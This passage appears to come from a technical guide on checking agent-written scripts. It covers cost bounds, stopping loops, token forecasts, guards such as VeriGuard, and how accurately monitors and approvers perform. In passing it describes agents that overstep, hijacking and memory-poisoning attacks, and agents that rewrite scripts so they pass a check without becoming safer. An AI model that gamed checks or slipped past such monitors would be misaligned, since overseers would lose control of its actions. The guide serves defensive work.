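The analyser starts with a weight for each operation, which is the amount of a resource the operation uses. When it counts calls to outside services, `requests.get` and `requests.post` each have a weight of 1, and everything else has a weight of 0. If the weights are in dollars or seconds, the same method bounds spending or time. Each weight must cover the operation's worst case. For example, the `requests` library follows redirects by default, so one `get` can send several requests unless the script turns redirects off.

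The analyser then needs to know how often each loop can repeat. A *ranking function* is a whole-number expression over the script's variables that is positive at the start of every round and has fallen by at least 1 by the start of the next. If *s* is the state at the start of one round and *t* the state at the start of the next, then

*r*(*s*) > 0 and *r*(*s*) > *r*(*t*)

If the expression equals 7 before the loop, the loop can run at most seven times. Analysers often look for an expression of a fixed form, such as *ax* + *by* + *c*, and have a solver find the coefficients.

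Suppose that the billing service numbers its pages from 1 to *P* and puts at most 100 invoices on each. For the outer loop of the invoice script, *P* − `page` + 1 is a ranking function. It equals *P* on the first page and 1 on the last. For the inner loop, the number of invoices left on the page works. Each page therefore costs one `get` and at most 100 posts:

calls ≤ *P* × (1 + 100) = 101*P*

Fifty pages give at most 5,050 calls. At $0.002 each, they cost $10.10, and at 0.2 seconds each, they take about 17 minutes.

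This bound fails if a reply can point to the same page again, because *P* − `page` + 1 then stops decreasing. If the service never stops returning `next`, there is no bound, so the script needs a page limit.

How many times a loop runs can depend on a number that an earlier loop computed. To handle this, the analyser KoAT, described in Lommen and Giesl's *Modular Automatic Complexity Analysis of Recursive Integer Programs* (2025), also derives *size bounds*, which are upper limits on how large each variable can become. In their example, one loop runs *x* times and adds the factorials of *x*, *x* − 1 and so on to a variable *y*. A second loop triples a small number and doubles *y* until the small number catches up with *y*, which takes at most log₂(*y*) + 2 rounds. KoAT uses the bound on the first loop to show that *y* grows to at most *y* + *x* · *x*ˣ, then substitutes this for *y* in the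 second loop's formula.

### Functions that call themselves

For a function that calls itself, an analyser can write a *recurrence*, which expresses the cost for one input in terms of the cost for a smaller one. Suppose the agent rewrites the invoice loop as a function that handles one page and then calls itself for the rest. If *C*(*p*) is the largest number of calls with *p* pages left, then

*C*(0) = 0 and *C*(*p*) = 101 + *C*(*p* − 1)

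The solution is *C*(*P*) = 101*P*, the same as for the loop. If a badly written retry makes the function process the remaining pages twice, the recurrence becomes *C*(*p*) = 101 + 2*C*(*p* − 1), with the solution *C*(*P*) = 101 × (2ᴾ − 1). Ten pages could then lead to 103,323 calls instead of 1,010.

KoAT uses a more general recurrence. Consider one step of a recursive program, and suppose each function makes at most one call at a time. Let *n*₀ limit how often the step can occur on a path without making a recursive call itself. Let *n*₁ limit the number of steps on a path that make recursive calls, and *n*₂ the depth of those calls. The step then runs at most this many times in total:

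*n*₀ + *n*₂ × (1 + 2*n*₀) × *n*₁^*n*₂

The depth appears as an exponent, so the bound can grow quickly when each function makes several recursive calls one after another. A function that computes the factorial of *a* makes only one recursive call, so *n*₀ = 0, *n*₁ = 1 and *n*₂ = *a*, and the bound is *a*.

### Amortised analysis

Multiplying the number of rounds by the maximum for a single round can give a bound that is far too high. Suppose the invoice script collects large invoices in a list, and after some pages it posts every invoice in the list and empties it. The list can hold up to 100*P* invoices, and the script might post them after any of the *P* pages, so multiplication gives 100*P*² posts, or 250,000 for 50 pages. But the script adds each invoice to the list only once and removes it after posting it, so it can make at most 100*P* posts, or 5,000.

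*Amortised analysis* derives the lower figure by assigning each state of the program a *potential*, which works like prepaid credit. *Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) gives two conditions: the potential never becomes negative, and no step costs more than the amount by which it lowers the potential. The total cost then can't exceed the initial potential. For posts from the list, this potential works:

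Φ = 100 × (pages not yet fetched) + (invoices in the list)

Fetching a page lowers the first term by 100 and raises the second by at most 100. Each post adds 1 to the total and removes one invoice from the list, which lowers Φ by 1. At the start, the list is empty and the script has fetched no pages, so Φ = 100*P*.

An analyser can find such a formula by leaving the coefficients blank, collecting linear constraints on them from the program, and solving them with a standard linear-programming solver. Resource Aware ML (RaML) does this for a subset of OCaml, according to *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019). *Bounded Expectations* (2017) points out that the derivation also serves as a certificate for the bound. An approver therefore wouldn't have to rely only on the analyser's answer.

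A script can also give back some resources, such as disk space. *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with the Quantum Physicist's Method* (2021) therefore distinguishes the peak amount in use at any time from the net amount used by the end. If a script downloads and deletes a one-gigabyte file 50 times in a row, its peak disk use is one gigabyte and its net disk use is zero. An approver whose disk is nearly full needs to know the peak to tell whether the script will run out of space.

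### How many programs analysers can bound

No analyser can find a bound for every program that has one. Lommen and Giesl tested KoAT on 883 small benchmark programs with a limit of five minutes each. Their results include an older analyser, CoFloCo, for comparison:

| Result | KoAT | CoFloCo |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with a finite bound | 583 (66%) | 464 (53%) |
| Bound that grows at most linearly | 420 | 359 |
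| Average time when successful | 3.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

Another tool proved that 231 of the programs have no finite bound, so KoAT succeeded on 89% of the remaining 652. It also proved that 43 other programs always stop, but couldn't determine how soon, which an approver with a budget needs to know.

The programs KoAT could bound averaged 17 lines, about the same as the invoice script, but they use only whole numbers, with no strings, files or network requests. Before KoAT could analyse the invoice script, someone would have to translate it and replace the billing replies with numbers such as *P*. The 89% is therefore weak evidence about scripts that agents write. The comparison also groups bounds by how fast they grow, so 1,000*n* counts the same as *n*, even though the first could be a thousand times over budget.

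### Bounds for budgets, estimates for schedules

A worst-case bound covers every run that satisfies the assumptions, while an estimate describes a likely run. For the invoice script, the two can be far apart:

| Case | Calls | Cost | Time at 0.2 seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for 50 pages | 5,050 | $10.10 | About 17 minutes |
| November, with three pages and 40 large invoices | 43 | About 9 cents | About 9 seconds |

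An approver needs the worst case for a budget, because the department can't recover money the script has already spent. An estimate is usually more useful for a schedule, because reserving 17 minutes for a job that takes nine seconds wastes time, and a late finish often does no harm. But if another job has to start at a fixed time, the approver needs the worst case for the schedule too.

The 17 minutes is an estimate rather than a bound, because 0.2 seconds is only a typical duration and the script's calls have no time limit. With a 10-second limit on each call, the worst case would be 50,500 seconds, or about 14 hours, which is a correct bound but nearly useless for planning.

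### Quotes from the services themselves

Some services estimate the cost of an operation before running it. BigQuery, Google's database service, offers a *dry run* that checks a query and reports how many bytes it would read. Under on-demand pricing, the charge depends on this number. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* states that the figure assumes the tables don't change before the query runs. For *clustered* tables, which BigQuery stores in sorted blocks so that queries can skip some of them, the figure is an upper bound.

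A dry run is more reliable than guessing from the query's text. An agent might add `LIMIT 1000` to make a query cheaper, but on a table without clustering, BigQuery still reads and charges for the same data. The dry run's estimate leaves out the cost of storing the results, and it covers only one query. If a script runs that query once per invoice, the approver has to multiply the estimate by an upper bound on the number of loop iterations.

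BigQuery users can also set a maximum number of billed bytes, and a query whose estimate exceeds it fails without a charge. On a clustered table, this can block a query that would have stayed within the limit.

Estimates for a whole cloud configuration depend more on guesswork. Google's pricing calculator estimates the monthly cost of BigQuery from the amount of data the user expects to query and store. With capacity-based pricing, the user enters a minimum and maximum number of *slots*, BigQuery's units of computing power, and estimates how much of the extra capacity the work will use. These estimates can be too low if the workload turns out to be larger than expected. However, BigQuery never exceeds the maximum number of slots, so assuming full use all month gives the maximum computing cost. Google Cloud recommends comparing the estimate with actual bills. A billing budget only sends alerts,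 whereas a daily quota stops further queries.

The sender of an Ethereum transaction pays for *gas*, a measure of the computation the transaction needs. A node can estimate the gas by running the transaction against the blockchain's current state without recording it. GetBlock's *eth_estimateGas*, a node provider's documentation, says the estimate is usually too high because the node adds a small margin. MetaMask's *eth_estimateGas* warns that it may be "significantly more" than the gas used. The estimate can also be too low if the transaction needs more gas than the pending block's limit, according to Omniatech's *eth_estimateGas*.

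Even an accurate gas estimate doesn't determine the fee, because it leaves out the price of gas, which varies. Other transactions may also change the state before this one runs, causing it to take a different execution path. An approver should therefore set a maximum fee rather than treat the estimate as a limit.

### Agent programs that never stop

The programs that run agents contain loops too. A model requests a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the longer conversation and decides what to do next. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, a study from July 2026, searched for such loops without an effective limit. Their analyser, IAL-Scan, works in four steps:

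1. It parses the Python code and lists loops, retries, limits, calls to models and tools, and data that grows from round to round. It also models eight agent frameworks, because a framework can create a loop that no `while` or `for` in the project's code reveals.
2. It connects these parts in a graph and finds the cycles.
3. It keeps cycles that an agent can reach and that repeat something costly or make stored data grow.
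4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A cap on an inner loop doesn't limit an outer one, and an exit that depends on the model's answer doesn't count as a limit.

A language model then filters out likely false alarms. In one confirmed case, an assistant published by NVIDIA asks its model for an answer and, if the answer is empty, adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

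IAL-Scan analysed 6,549 public agent projects and reported 74 loops. Manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. That figure depends heavily on the language model that filters the candidates, because only one in five of the 340 candidates was a confirmed loop. In two repeat runs, the filter kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. The researchers found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed by checking the reports of two other methods, so its true detection rate is unknown.

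Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up charges for model use, 19 could fill the model's context window, and five could exhaust an outside tool's request limit. Hou and colleagues classify these harms but don't put a dollar figure on them. A simple calculation shows how fast the charges can grow. Suppose a conversation starts with 5,000 tokens, the pieces of text by which providers charge, and each round adds 1,000. The model reads the whole conversation again every time:

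| Rounds | Input tokens in total | Cost at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,475,000 | $1.48 |
| 500 | 127,250,000 | $127.25 |

Running ten times as many rounds costs about 86 times as much. Providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't stop the growth.

IAL-Scan wouldn't report the invoice script, because it deliberately filters out loops that fetch one page after another. Most such loops end, so the filter prevents many false alarms. But an approver can't treat the lack of a warning from such a tool as evidence that a script stops. The study covers published agent applications, not the scripts that agents write during a task.

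### How well token spending can be predicted

A script that calls a model a fixed number of times has a token limit that can be calculated like any other bound. If it summarises at most 5,000 invoices, cuts each input to 2,000 tokens and caps each answer at 500, it can use at most 12.5 million tokens. No such formula exists for an agent that decides after each call whether to make another, so its user has to rely on an estimate.

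AI models are poor at predicting how many tokens they will use on a task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models each attempt 500 software repairs four times. The most expensive attempt at a repair used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. They also had each model inspect the task and predict its own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. All eight models tended to underestimate, so budgets based on their predictions would tend to be too low.

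Predicting with GPT-5.2 also added less than 6% to the cost of the task itself, but with two older Claude models, predicting cost more than twice as much as the task. People aren't a good substitute, since experts' ratings of a task's difficulty were only weakly related to the tokens it needed. Bai and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may predict better, but differences between runs of the same task would still limit any prediction.

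In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small statistical model on recorded runs. It makes a forecast before the run and updates it after every call to the agent's model. The main idea is to track how much text each part of the run adds, because every later call processes that text again. If an agent opens a 20,000-token file and then makes 30 more calls, that file adds 600,000 input tokens.

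| Time of forecast | TokenCast's error compared with the best alternative | Totals inside TokenCast's 90% range | Totals inside the agent's own 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 2.2% higher | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| After completed calls | 27.8% lower | 91.2% | 77.0% |

The gain thus comes almost entirely from watching the run. Even the 82% required ranges about 750,000 tokens wide on average. If a user set a budget at the top of the agent's own range, runs would exceed it far more often than the "90%" suggests. TokenCast also needs examples of similar work. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its error after completed calls was 47% higher than that of the agent's own predictions, but with 20 example tasks it was 15% lower.

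Forecasts can help decide when to stop a run. When Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs, stopping rules based on TokenCast's forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and just as many runs finished. The replay doesn't show whether those runs solved their tasks.

### Adding a limit and proving that it holds

If a script has no bound, the agent can add one. For the invoice script, the simplest way is to count every call:

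```python
calls = 0

def count_call():
    global calls
    if calls >= 5_050:
        sys.exit("call limit reached")
    calls += 1
```

The script runs `count_call()` immediately before each `get` and each `post`, so there can't be more requests than counted calls. The function adds 1 to `calls` only when the value is below 5,050, so `calls` can't exceed 5,050. The limit of $10.10 therefore holds for any number of pages and any page size, provided that the price per call is right and redirects are off.

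The counter also gives the outer loop a ranking function, 5,051 − `calls`, which falls by at least 1 in every completed round. The script must therefore stop even if the service keeps returning `next`, as long as each call eventually returns. Whether an analyser can prove this may depend on the comparison operator. With `>=`, an interval analysis (after widening and one more pass) finds that `calls` stays in [0, 5050]. With `==`, it may fail, because an interval can't leave out a single number in its middle.

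The script's behavior at the limit also matters. If the agent had written `while page and page <= 50`, the script would leave the loop after page 50 and carry on. If those pages were all empty, `count` would still be zero and the script would delete the month's folder, although page 51 might contain invoices. Calling `sys.exit` at the limit stops the script before it reaches the deletion.

A limit outside the script adds protection because it holds even if the analyser overlooked a call or the agent later removes the counter. The Linux command `timeout` can stop the whole script after a set time, a proxy can count its requests, and a service can enforce a quota. For agent programs, Hou and colleagues recommend limits on steps, retries and conversation size.

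The agent can have the invoice script fetch all the pages before it posts any reports, so that a limit doesn't stop it partway through posting. For November, fetching the pages takes three calls and finds 40 large invoices. The script can then show the approver that posting the reports will take exactly 40 calls and cost eight cents.

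## Ordering the checks and measuring their accuracy

Few scripts need every method described so far. An agent may propose dozens of commands in an hour, most of them harmless, so it makes sense to run the fastest check first and use slower ones only for the questions that remain.

### A working order

| Step | Typical time for a short script | What it can settle | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
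| Rules | Milliseconds | Whether the script names a forbidden operation, or only permitted ones | Operations whose arguments the text leaves open |
| Abstract interpretation | Seconds | That an operation always stays within its limits | Warnings it can't rule out |
| Symbolic search | A fixed budget, such as a minute | Whether an input exists that makes a warning come true | Harmful inputs, and warnings still open |
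| Trial run | The script's own running time plus a second or so | What the script does on one input | A list of observed effects |
| Approver | Seconds for a model, minutes for a person | Whether the user wants these effects | A decision with a reason |

A script can leave this sequence early. If the rules cover every operation and allow them all, it can run. If the symbolic search finds a harmful input, the script skips the trial run and goes back to the agent with that input, because the code has to change anyway. When an analysis reaches its time limit, the warning stays open and moves to the next step. Only a proof should close it, not an unfinished search or an uneventful trial run.

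In Claude Code's auto mode, a slower second stage reviews the warnings from a quick first stage and dismisses some by judgement. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of real actions in which Claude went too far. Adding the second stage cuts wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%, because it clears about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. It doesn't review the ones the first stage missed.

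The order can change with the script. In tests of Caper, Wu and colleagues measured a median of 347 milliseconds for taking a snapshot and 81 for running the command, which is faster than many symbolic searches. For a short command with only local effects, the trial can therefore come directly after the rules. The search should come before the trial if the script contacts real services or if harm depends on an unusual input, because the search can supply inputs worth trying. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes requests in ordinary language, combines the two methods in the same way, proposing symbolic execution to explore a script's possible inputs and disposable sandboxes to test them.

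### The invoice script from start to finish

Suppose the department wants to run the invoice script every month. The second argument will always be `/srv/archive`, but another program will supply `month`.

The rule checker finds one deletion, two network calls and a secret key. It reads the `settings` file as text, without importing it, and fills in the two addresses. The department's rules require a review of every deletion, so the script moves on to the next check.

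Abstract interpretation leaves three warnings: the deletion may reach any folder, nothing limits the number of requests, and complete invoices go to the auditors. Label tracking shows that the token goes only to the billing service, provided that billing replies never contain it.

The symbolic search checks the first two warnings. It finds that an empty `month` and an empty first reply cause the script to delete the whole archive. It also finds that a reply whose `next` is 1 sends the script back to page 1, so getting the same reply each time can keep it running forever. No solver can determine whether the auditors should receive the invoices, so that warning goes straight to the approver.

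The script now goes back to the agent with the two harmful inputs and a request to confirm the audit address. The agent makes three edits:

```python
import re

if not re.fullmatch("[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}", month):
    sys.exit("month must have the form YYYY-MM")
if AUDIT_URL != "https://audit.example.com/invoices":
    sys.exit("unexpected audit address")

pages = 0
while page:
    pages += 1
    if pages > 100:
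        sys.exit("page limit reached")
    # the rest of the loop stays the same
```

Someone in the finance department has to confirm the address in the second test. The test then protects against a later change to `settings`. The agent also passes `allow_redirects=False` to both network calls, so a redirect can't forward an invoice to another address.

The edited script goes through the checks again, starting with the rules. This time, an analyser that summarises strings as patterns proves that the deletion can reach only a single month's folder. It also proves that the script makes at most 100 requests to the billing service. If a page holds at most 100 invoices, the script can make at most 10,000 posts, and at $0.002 per call the requests and posts together cost at most $20.20.

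The script then gets two trial runs on a copy of the archive. In one, a proxy forwards the billing requests for `2026-11` but records each post and answers it with a placeholder. The script makes three requests, attempts 40 posts and deletes nothing. In the other, a stub returns an empty list, and the script deletes only the folder `2026-11` from the copy. The approver now has to decide whether the department wants these effects.

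### When a check can't decide

A check ends with "unknown" if it runs out of time, reaches code it can't analyze or depends on a reply that nobody has verified. The approver shouldn't treat "unknown" as "safe", but doesn't always have to reject the script.

For a script that an agent has just written, asking the agent to rewrite it is usually the best first response. The request should name the obstacle, such as `getattr(shutil, name)`, which the agent could replace with a direct call to the function it needs. Attempts should be limited, because an agent that keeps rewriting may produce a version that passes the check but is no safer. In auto mode, Claude is instructed to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

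If a rewrite doesn't help, the approver can allow the script with a guard that limits it while it runs. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a Google example in which generated code runs in a sandbox with no network, limited memory and a five-second time limit. A separate gateway checks outgoing tool calls against fixed rules, such as a maximum transaction amount, and can block a $10,000 refund even if a hostile message has led the agent to attempt it.

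The department could run the invoice script in a container where only `/srv/archive/2026-11` is writable. The rest of the archive would be safe even if every analysis had failed. But a guard can stop a script halfway, for instance after it has reported 20 of 40 invoices, so guards work best for scripts that are safe to run again.

That leaves refusal for effects that can't be undone or limited by a guard. CARE, which sends only its undecided cases to a language model, similarly refuses commands it can't parse if they contain signs of danger, so that broken syntax isn't an easy way past the check.

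### VeriGuard

A guard is itself a program and can have faults. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system from Google that verifies the guard in advance and then applies it to each action. It prepares the guard in four steps:

1. A language model turns a rule in ordinary language into a short Python function, the *policy*, and writes a list of conditions that the policy must meet.
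2. A model looks for ambiguities in the rule. The user resolves them, or the system picks the most plausible reading.
3. The system generates tests and corrects the policy until it passes or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the policy meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

The proof has the form {*A*} *p* {*B*}, which means that if condition *A* holds when the policy *p* starts, *p* finishes with condition *B* true. For the invoice script, *B* might be "if the policy allows a deletion, the target is a single month's folder". While the agent works, a language model extracts the arguments of each proposed action, and the policy returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

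The main test used Agent Security Bench, which attacks simulated agents in ten settings, for example with hostile instructions in a request or false entries in the agent's memory. The researchers also tried a plain guardrail, in which a model reads the same information and judges the action directly. No attack succeeded against either defence, but they differed in how many tasks the agents completed:

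| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack with the guardrail | Tasks completed under attack with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

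The guardrail's averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 are about five points lower than the paper's figures for each kind of attack imply, but VeriGuard would still be ahead with those averages corrected.

The benchmark provides no evidence that the formal proof stops attacks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the unverified policy cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about half to 10%, and later checks cut it to zero before they added Nagini, the tool that does the proof. A proof could still matter against attacks that the tests don't cover.

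The response to a violation made a large difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the offending tool call let it complete 44.6% of tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken, without blocking anything, raised that to 62.1% but let 11.9% of attacks succeed. Doing both stopped all attacks and raised completion to the 63.3% in the table. This supports sending a refused script back with the reason for the refusal.

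VeriGuard still depends on language models to write the conditions and extract the arguments. If the conditions are wrong, Nagini proves the wrong thing, so Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to check them. If the model extracted the month as `2026-11` when the script was about to use an empty string, even a verified policy would allow the deletion. For a script, a wrapper around `rmtree` could avoid this by passing the actual path to the policy.

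### What the approver should receive

A report to the approver should list every effect with its limit and the basis for that limit, so that a proof doesn't look the same as an assumption. For the edited invoice script, the list might be:

| Effect | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a folder | One month's folder in `/srv/archive`, and only if the billing service returns no invoices | Proof |
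| Sends the token and the month to the billing service | 100 requests | Proof |
| Sends complete invoices above $10,000 to the auditors | 40 for November, 10,000 for any month | Trial run for November, assumed page size for the maximum |
| Spends money | About 9 cents for November, $20.20 for any month | The same, plus the price per call |

Each serious effect should also come with an input that triggers it, so that the approver can repeat the run on a copy. For the deletion, this is the command `python invoices.py 2026-11 /srv/archive` with an empty list as the first billing reply. Granberry and colleagues' bug reports are a good example, since each includes a test that reproduces the fault.

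The report should list each assumption about a stub next to the effects that depend on it. The deletion is correct only if an empty list means the month has no invoices. If nobody has checked what the service returns during an outage, or when the token has no access to a month, the report should mark that assumption as unverified. It should also list the assumptions that a page holds at most 100 invoices, that billing replies never contain the token, and that `/srv/archive` isn't a link to another place.

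The report must also identify the paths that no analysis explored. Here the proofs cover every value of `month`, but only when the second argument is `/srv/archive`. Neither trial run included a lost connection or an error partway through the pages. A hash of the script and of `settings` lets the approver's system withdraw approval if either file changes.

If the report has to be shortened, the description of these gaps should be cut last. When a report is too long, Caper first groups the files by folder and then reduces them to counts. It always includes whether the command finished, how many events it left out, and which network replies were simulated.

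Even a good report may add little if a person has to review every command. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 dangerous commands, including 800 that the tester approved. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more. The testers saw ordinary permission prompts, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with a list of effects. But it suggests reserving human review for the few questions that need a person's knowledge, such as whether the auditors should have customers' bank details.

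### Measuring accuracy

An approver needs to know each check's recall, here called the *detection rate*, and its *false-block rate*, the share of harmless scripts it stops.

The easiest test is to seed faults in approved scripts, for instance by removing the date check from the invoice script or letting it leave the loop at the page limit. The tester knows the right answer in advance, but the test covers only faults the tester thought of. Checking repaired versions as well, as SaSh's developers did, shows whether the warning goes away with the fault.

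Harmless twins, like those used to test Caper, are a stricter control. Wu and colleagues built 102 pairs of dangerous and harmless tools from 13 small projects and ran all 204 tools to confirm the labels. They also gave two language models the full code and the resulting file changes, and all 1,224 of the models' judgements matched the labels. Because the pairs are variations on the same 13 projects, they provide less independent evidence than 102 unrelated pairs would.

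A check scores too well on scripts that its developers used to tune it, so they need to hold some scripts out until they have finished tuning. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against attacks that Apollo Research had shared, Apollo tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. CARE's detection rate fell from 75.9% in its own held-out test to 2.0% when the harm was inside a tool.

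None of these sets shows how a check performs on the scripts that agents write in ordinary work. *AgentLogs* (2026) provides full logs of hundreds of thousands of coding-agent sessions on GitHub, nearly all of them from one product, Copilot's cloud agent. Earlier collections were less suitable because some omitted the logs or removed the tool inputs, and others recorded agents on tasks that researchers had chosen.

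Real logs aren't labeled, and harmful scripts are rare. If 2% are harmful, someone has to examine about 5,000 scripts to find 100 harmful ones. The sample must include scripts that a check allowed, because examining only the blocked ones, though quicker, would reveal none of the harmful scripts that the check missed.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects a more concentrated set of harmful cases from agents' own work. The agents complete a task but do damage along the way, as when a script wipes a log's existing entries. About 51% of the cases involve deleting, wiping or truncating data, and 23% involve loosening permissions. The researchers chose these cases because they were harmful, so the figures don't show how often agents cause harm.

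### Base rates

How often a block is right depends on how common harmful scripts are. If a share *h* of scripts is harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

share of blocks that are right = *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scripts are harmful. At the rates from Caper's trial-run tests, 84.3% detection and 1.0% false blocks, the approver would block about 17 harmful scripts and 10 harmless ones. About 63% of its blocks would be correct, and it would miss about three harmful scripts. Without the observed effects, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. At that rate, it would block about 606 harmless scripts, and fewer than 3% of its blocks would be correct even if it still caught 17 harmful scripts.

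The share changes quickly with the base rate:

| Harmful scripts per 1,000 | Harmful scripts stopped | Harmless scripts stopped | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| 1 | About 1 | 10 | 8% |

The 63% is also uncertain because the test included only 102 twins. The 95% confidence interval for Caper's false-block rate runs from 0.2% to 5.3%. If 20 of every 1,000 scripts are harmful, 90% of blocks would be correct at the lower rate and 25% at the higher rate. An approver would need a test with thousands of harmless scripts to narrow this range.

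Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about systems that detect computer break-ins, and concluded that false alarms are their limiting factor. Recent monitors for AI agents have the same difficulty. *StepShield* (2026) compares two of them on a test set in which 8.1% of the agents' runs go wrong. A language model catches 95.4% of these runs and wrongly flags 5.6% of the rest, so 60% of its alerts are right. A static rule checker catches 86% but wrongly flags 78% of the rest, so only 8.9% of its alerts are right.

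*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a hijacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time, but if 2% of runs are hijacked, it gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The detectors in that study also flagged harmless runs more often when they resembled attacks than when they were ordinary, so test results depend on which harmless runs are included. The twins are an extreme case for an approver that sees only text, so its false-block rate on everyday scripts could be much lower than 61.8%.

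A test set with too many harmful cases makes alerts look more accurate than they would be in normal use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the runs in one test were failures, and at least 97% of the alerts were correct. The paper calculates that if a detector catches 63.2% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of other runs, 25% of its alerts would be correct when 5% of runs fail, and 6% when 1% fail. It recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

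That number is larger if the agent deals with most blocks itself. In the example with 20 harmful scripts, the check stopped 27 scripts, ten of them harmless. The agent might need to rewrite each harmless script only once, whereas a person who had to review all 27 might begin to approve them without reading. Lowering the false-block rate would not stop the three harmful scripts that get through, so the department would have to rely on guards and backups for those.
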